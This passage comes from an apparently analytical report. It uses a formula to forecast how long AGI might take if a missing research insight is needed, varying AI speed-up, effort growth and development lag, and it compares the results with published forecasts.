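One formula can hold all the inputs, provided that we treat each of them as constant. Suppose that research effort has grown at a steady rate g and continues to do so. After t more years, the field has added (e^(gt) − 1) times as much effort as it had spent before. AI multiplies that new effort by m, its speed-up of the search. A change in the search share multiplies it again by q, the share from now on divided by the average share so far. The chance that the insight is still missing is the old total divided by the new one, raised to the power k, where k is roughly the percentage chance of success for each 1% rise in effort. After the discovery, AGI takes another d years, the development lag. So for any t longer than d,

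P(AGI within t years | insight needed) = 1 − [1 + m × q × (e^(g(t − d)) − 1)]^(−k)

Because m and q appear only as a product, doubling the share of research that looks for new methods helps exactly as much as using AI to double the speed of the search.

### An illustrative forecast

Start at the end of 2026 and assume the following:

- g = 0.11, which is Davidson's preferred growth rate for the field;
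- k = 1, which without AI gives a 10% chance of discovery every year, the same as Ryan Greenblatt's rough rate of one massive breakthrough per decade;
- q = 1, so the search share stays at its past average;
- d = 0 for now, so the forecast is for the insight alone.

The median wait is then ln(1 + 1/m)/g.

| AI's speed-up of the search, m | Median wait | Still missing after ten years |
|---|---|---|
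| 1 (no help) | 6.3 years | 33% |
| 1.78 | 4.1 years | 22% |
| 10 | 0.9 years | 5% |

(The first median is 6.6 years if the 11% compounds once a year instead of continuously.)

The middle value is close to METR's estimate of how much AI alone has sped up research at Anthropic. The highest is a little above Forethought's median estimate for fully automated AI research. Even full automation might give a much smaller speed-up. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, thought that if Anthropic replaced all its staff with AIs, a shortage of computing power might limit the speed-up to a doubling, or progress might go 10 or 20 times as fast. In the formula, a doubling gives a median wait of 3.7 years and a 20-fold speed-up gives about five months.

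A constant speed-up raises the chance of discovery most at the beginning. With m = 1.78, the chance is 17% in the first year and 12% in the tenth, and it keeps falling towards the 10% it would have been without AI. In the long run, the speed-up is equivalent to a head start of ln(m)/g years of ordinary research, or about 5 years for m = 1.78 and 21 years for m = 10.

### Changing one input at a time

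The next table adds a two-year development lag, so it gives the wait for AGI. It keeps m at 1.78 and changes one thing in each row.

| Change | Median wait for AGI | No AGI after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 years | 28% |
| No help from AI | 8.3 years | 41% |
| AI's speed-up doubles every two years | 4.6 years | 6% |
| The field has always grown by 3% a year | 16.9 years | 67% |
| The field has always grown by 21% a year | 4.1 years | 11% |
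| Growth falls from 11% to 4% at once | 6.6 years | 35% |
| k = 0.5 | 11.0 years | 53% |
| k = 2 | 3.9 years | 8% |
| Search share is half its past average | 8.8 years | 44% |
| Search share is twice its past average | 4.3 years | 17% |
| Search share is half until the end of 2030, then twice | 6.8 years | 22% |
| No development lag | 4.1 years | 22% |
| Five-year development lag | 9.1 years | 43% |

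The 3% and 21% come from the lowest and highest sources Davidson found. They matter so much because past growth determines how large one year's work is compared with everything before it. Changes in future growth matter less. Wiblin expects the growth in computing power for training to slow around 2030, and Davidson assumed that growth in researchers would fall to 4% after 2036. If growth in researchers fell to 4% immediately, the median would move by only half a year.

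The value of k matters more and is harder to estimate. The example insight from earlier sections is close to the k = 0.5 row. If we allow for uncertainty by giving equal weight to k values of 0.5, 1 and 2, the chance that the insight is still missing after 30 years rises from 2% to 6%.

Halving the search share roughly matches the earlier example, in which the share fell from 50% to 20% after 2017. But Genewein and colleagues expect paradigm shifts to come when researchers hit the limits of the current approach, so the share may rise later. In the row where it rises, the median is later than in the unchanged forecast, but a long wait is less likely. Someone who expects labs to react to a stall should therefore think the insight is less likely to be found within five years but more likely to be found within fifteen.

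The forecast also depends on the date from which effort is counted. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that a training run of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, cost only about $200,000 at the time and would cost about $30,000 five years later. If nobody could search properly until such experiments became cheap, most past effort is weak evidence of how hard the insight is to find. Counting only the 61% of effort spent since 2017 makes each new year's work 1.64 times as large relative to the effort counted. This has the same effect as multiplying m by 1.64 and cuts the median wait for AGI from 6.1 years to 4.7.

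AGI may need more than one insight. If it needs two unrelated ones, each as hard to find as this one, the median wait for both is 7.8 years instead of 4.1, not counting any lag. The chance that at least one is still missing after ten years is 39% instead of 22%.

### Why the speed-up is probably lower in this branch

The formula applies only if current AI lacks something that AGI needs. An AI that lacks something important is probably also a weaker researcher, so m, the research speedup from AI, should come from a lower range here than in the forecast as a whole. Using a general estimate of the speedup would make the forecast too optimistic.

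Suppose a forecaster thinks three values of m are equally likely. The lower the speed-up, the more likely an insight is missing. The numbers below are invented. The overall chance of a missing insight is 40%, as in the report's opening example, and the last column is calculated with Bayes' rule.

| Speed-up, m | Weight overall | Chance that an insight is missing | Weight if an insight is missing |
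|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 70% | 58% |
| 1.78 | 33% | 40% | 33% |
| 10 | 33% | 10% | 8% |

The forecast changes a lot depending on how one uses these weights:

| How the forecaster treats m | Median wait for the insight | Still missing after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the average, 4.26 | 1.9 years | 10% | 3% |
| Keeps three cases with equal weights | 3.1 years | 20% | 6% |
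| Keeps three cases, weighted for a missing insight | 4.9 years | 27% | 9% |

Averaging the speed-ups before calculating the wait is the worst mistake. The average is high only because of the case with m = 10, and a very fast search in that case does not shorten the wait in the others. Adjusting the weights for the missing insight then adds almost two more years to the median.

The size of the adjustment should depend on what is missing. AI can probably do research without data efficiency, so if that is missing, the chance of a missing insight might be about the same whatever m is, and the weights would stay equal. If originality is missing, the chance depends much more on m. Wiblin lists creativity and original insight among the abilities that current training may not produce, and treats the effect of automation on the pace of research as a separate uncertainty. But the two are connected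 if the pace is limited by a shortage of ideas rather than chips.

In an online discussion of METR's time horizons, one participant who expects AI to help with this kind of research estimated a speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times, "not 10x". They thought that LLMs could greatly speed up research in fields without an established framework, but that people probably wouldn't build the tools for it because, as in the circularity objection, building them would itself take new insights.

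### When effort makes no difference

In every case so far, more effort brings the insight closer. But more effort might not help. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule this out even for US productivity as a whole, so the forecast should give the possibility some weight.

For this case we can use the calendar-year prior again, with N = 20 and a start in 2017. The chance that the insight is still missing after t more years is 28/(28 + t), no matter how many researchers or AI systems join the search. That is 74% after 10 years, 58% after 20 and 48% after 30. If this case gets 20% of the weight and the three cases above share the rest, the median wait rises from 4.9 years to 6.3. The chance that the insight is still missing rises from 27% to 36% after 10 years, and from 3% to 12% after 30.

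The next table gives each case's share of the remaining probability, assuming that nobody has found the insight by then.

| Case | Weight now | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 10 | 7% | 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| m = 1.78 | 27% | 16% | 9% | 5% |
| m = 1 | 47% | 43% | 28% | 14% |
| Effort makes no difference | 20% | 40% | 63% | 81% |

So the slow cases account for nearly all of the long waits. Davidson found a similar pattern when he combined first-trial probabilities. He gave 1/10 and 1/100 equal weight as of 1956. By 2020 the weight on 1/10 had fallen to 17%, because AGI would probably have arrived by then if 1/10 were right.

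With the two-year lag, the combined forecast gives a 31% chance of AGI by the end of 2031, 57% by the end of 2036 and 79% by the end of 2046. The median is 8.3 years, or early 2035, the same as in the earlier row where AI gives no help. The help in the faster cases and the longer wait in the case where effort makes no difference happen to cancel out. With other weights they wouldn't, but a large speed-up in one part of this forecast can easily have little effect on the result.

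The forecast still assumes that each speed-up stays constant. If m doubles every two years in the two cases where AI already helps, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 rises only from 57% to 63%. Most of the remaining 37% comes from cases where m never gets above 1 or doesn't matter. To raise the forecast much further, a forecaster needs a reason to give those cases less weight.

### Published forecasts for this branch

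Few people have published forecast dates that assume AI is missing an insight. The best known is Byrnes's June 2025 estimate of "probably 5 to 25 years", or mid-2030 to mid-2050. The combined forecast gives that period a 64% probability, with 19% before it and 17% after it.

Byrnes's range is close to what the formula gives if AI doesn't speed up research. With m = 1, k = 1 and a two-year lag, the chance of AGI reaches 10% at the end of 2029 and 90% at the end of 2049. Byrnes expects LLMs to be no more than another research tool, so m = 1 is a fair reading of his view, and two years is the top of his own zero-to-two-year guess for the lag. The agreement doesn't confirm either forecast, because k = 1 is a guess and Byrnes didn't derive his range from a formula.

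In *Foom & Doom 1* he gives more informal reasons. To people who think 5 years is too soon, he replies that getting from the first LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023 took five years, including the time spent building huge data centres and training many experts, which wouldn't have to happen again. To people who think 25 years is too long, he replies that 2050 isn't far enough away to be confident of success by then. He doubts that anyone will succeed in under five years because of where researchers are now and how fast they have been moving.

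In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a median of 9 years for an advance as big as the transformer and 16 years for one as big as deep learning. If AI doesn't help, these medians correspond to lower values of k, about 0.7 and 0.4. With m = 1.78, the medians fall to 6.1 and 11.9 years.

One alignment researcher, who thinks LLMs most likely can't reach AGI or even automate research on LLMs, wrote in October 2025 that more than ten years until a better paradigm seemed implausibly long, because not many pieces were missing. If "implausibly long" means a 10% chance of taking more than ten years, k must be about 1.5 in the formula, with m = 1.78. So this forecast differs from the illustrative one because the researcher believes the insight is easier to find, and AI's help explains little of the difference.

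The same researcher put the lower end anywhere from zero to five years, depending on what is missing. If adding one simple trick to current methods is enough, someone may already have found it. If the field needs a new architecture and training method, and then has to scale them up, the minimum is five years. In the formula, this is mostly a disagreement about d.

The lag also explains most of the gap between the illustrative forecast and the view that AGI is extremely unlikely within seven years of a new paradigm's conception. With d = 7 and m = 1.78, AGI can't arrive before the end of 2033, and the chance that it arrives by the end of 2036 is 41%.

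Shorter forecasts need a larger speed-up or an easier insight. The sceptic who wrote in mid-2026 that transformers won't become transformative AI still expected transformative AI in 2 to 10 years. If that forecast reaches 90% at ten years, then with k = 1 and a two-year lag, the search must run about 6.4 times as fast as it would without AI. Setting m to 1.78 and k to about 1.8 gives the same result.

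Hassabis's forecast of two to three years is more optimistic still. It includes the possibility that current methods suffice, but he thinks AGI probably needs another big innovation or two, so most of its probability belongs in the branch where an insight is missing. A median of three years requires m to be about 8.6 with a two-year lag, or 2.6 with no lag. He expects today's large models to be a key part of AGI, so a short lag is consistent with his view if the innovations turn out to be additions to those models.

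Published dates for AGI also depend on how and when people ask. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts' median date moved by more than 69 years when a survey asked about AI automating all labour instead of AI doing most professions as well as a typical person. It also describes evidence from a small dataset that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when someone asks them. Byrnes's range overlaps with that one, and the longest forecasts Wiblin mentions (15, 20 or 25 years) fall within it.

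But an unbiased forecast can give the same remaining wait year after year. With k fixed at 1 and no help from AI, the median wait is 6.3 years in 2027 and will still be 6.3 years in 2037 if nobody has found the insight by then.
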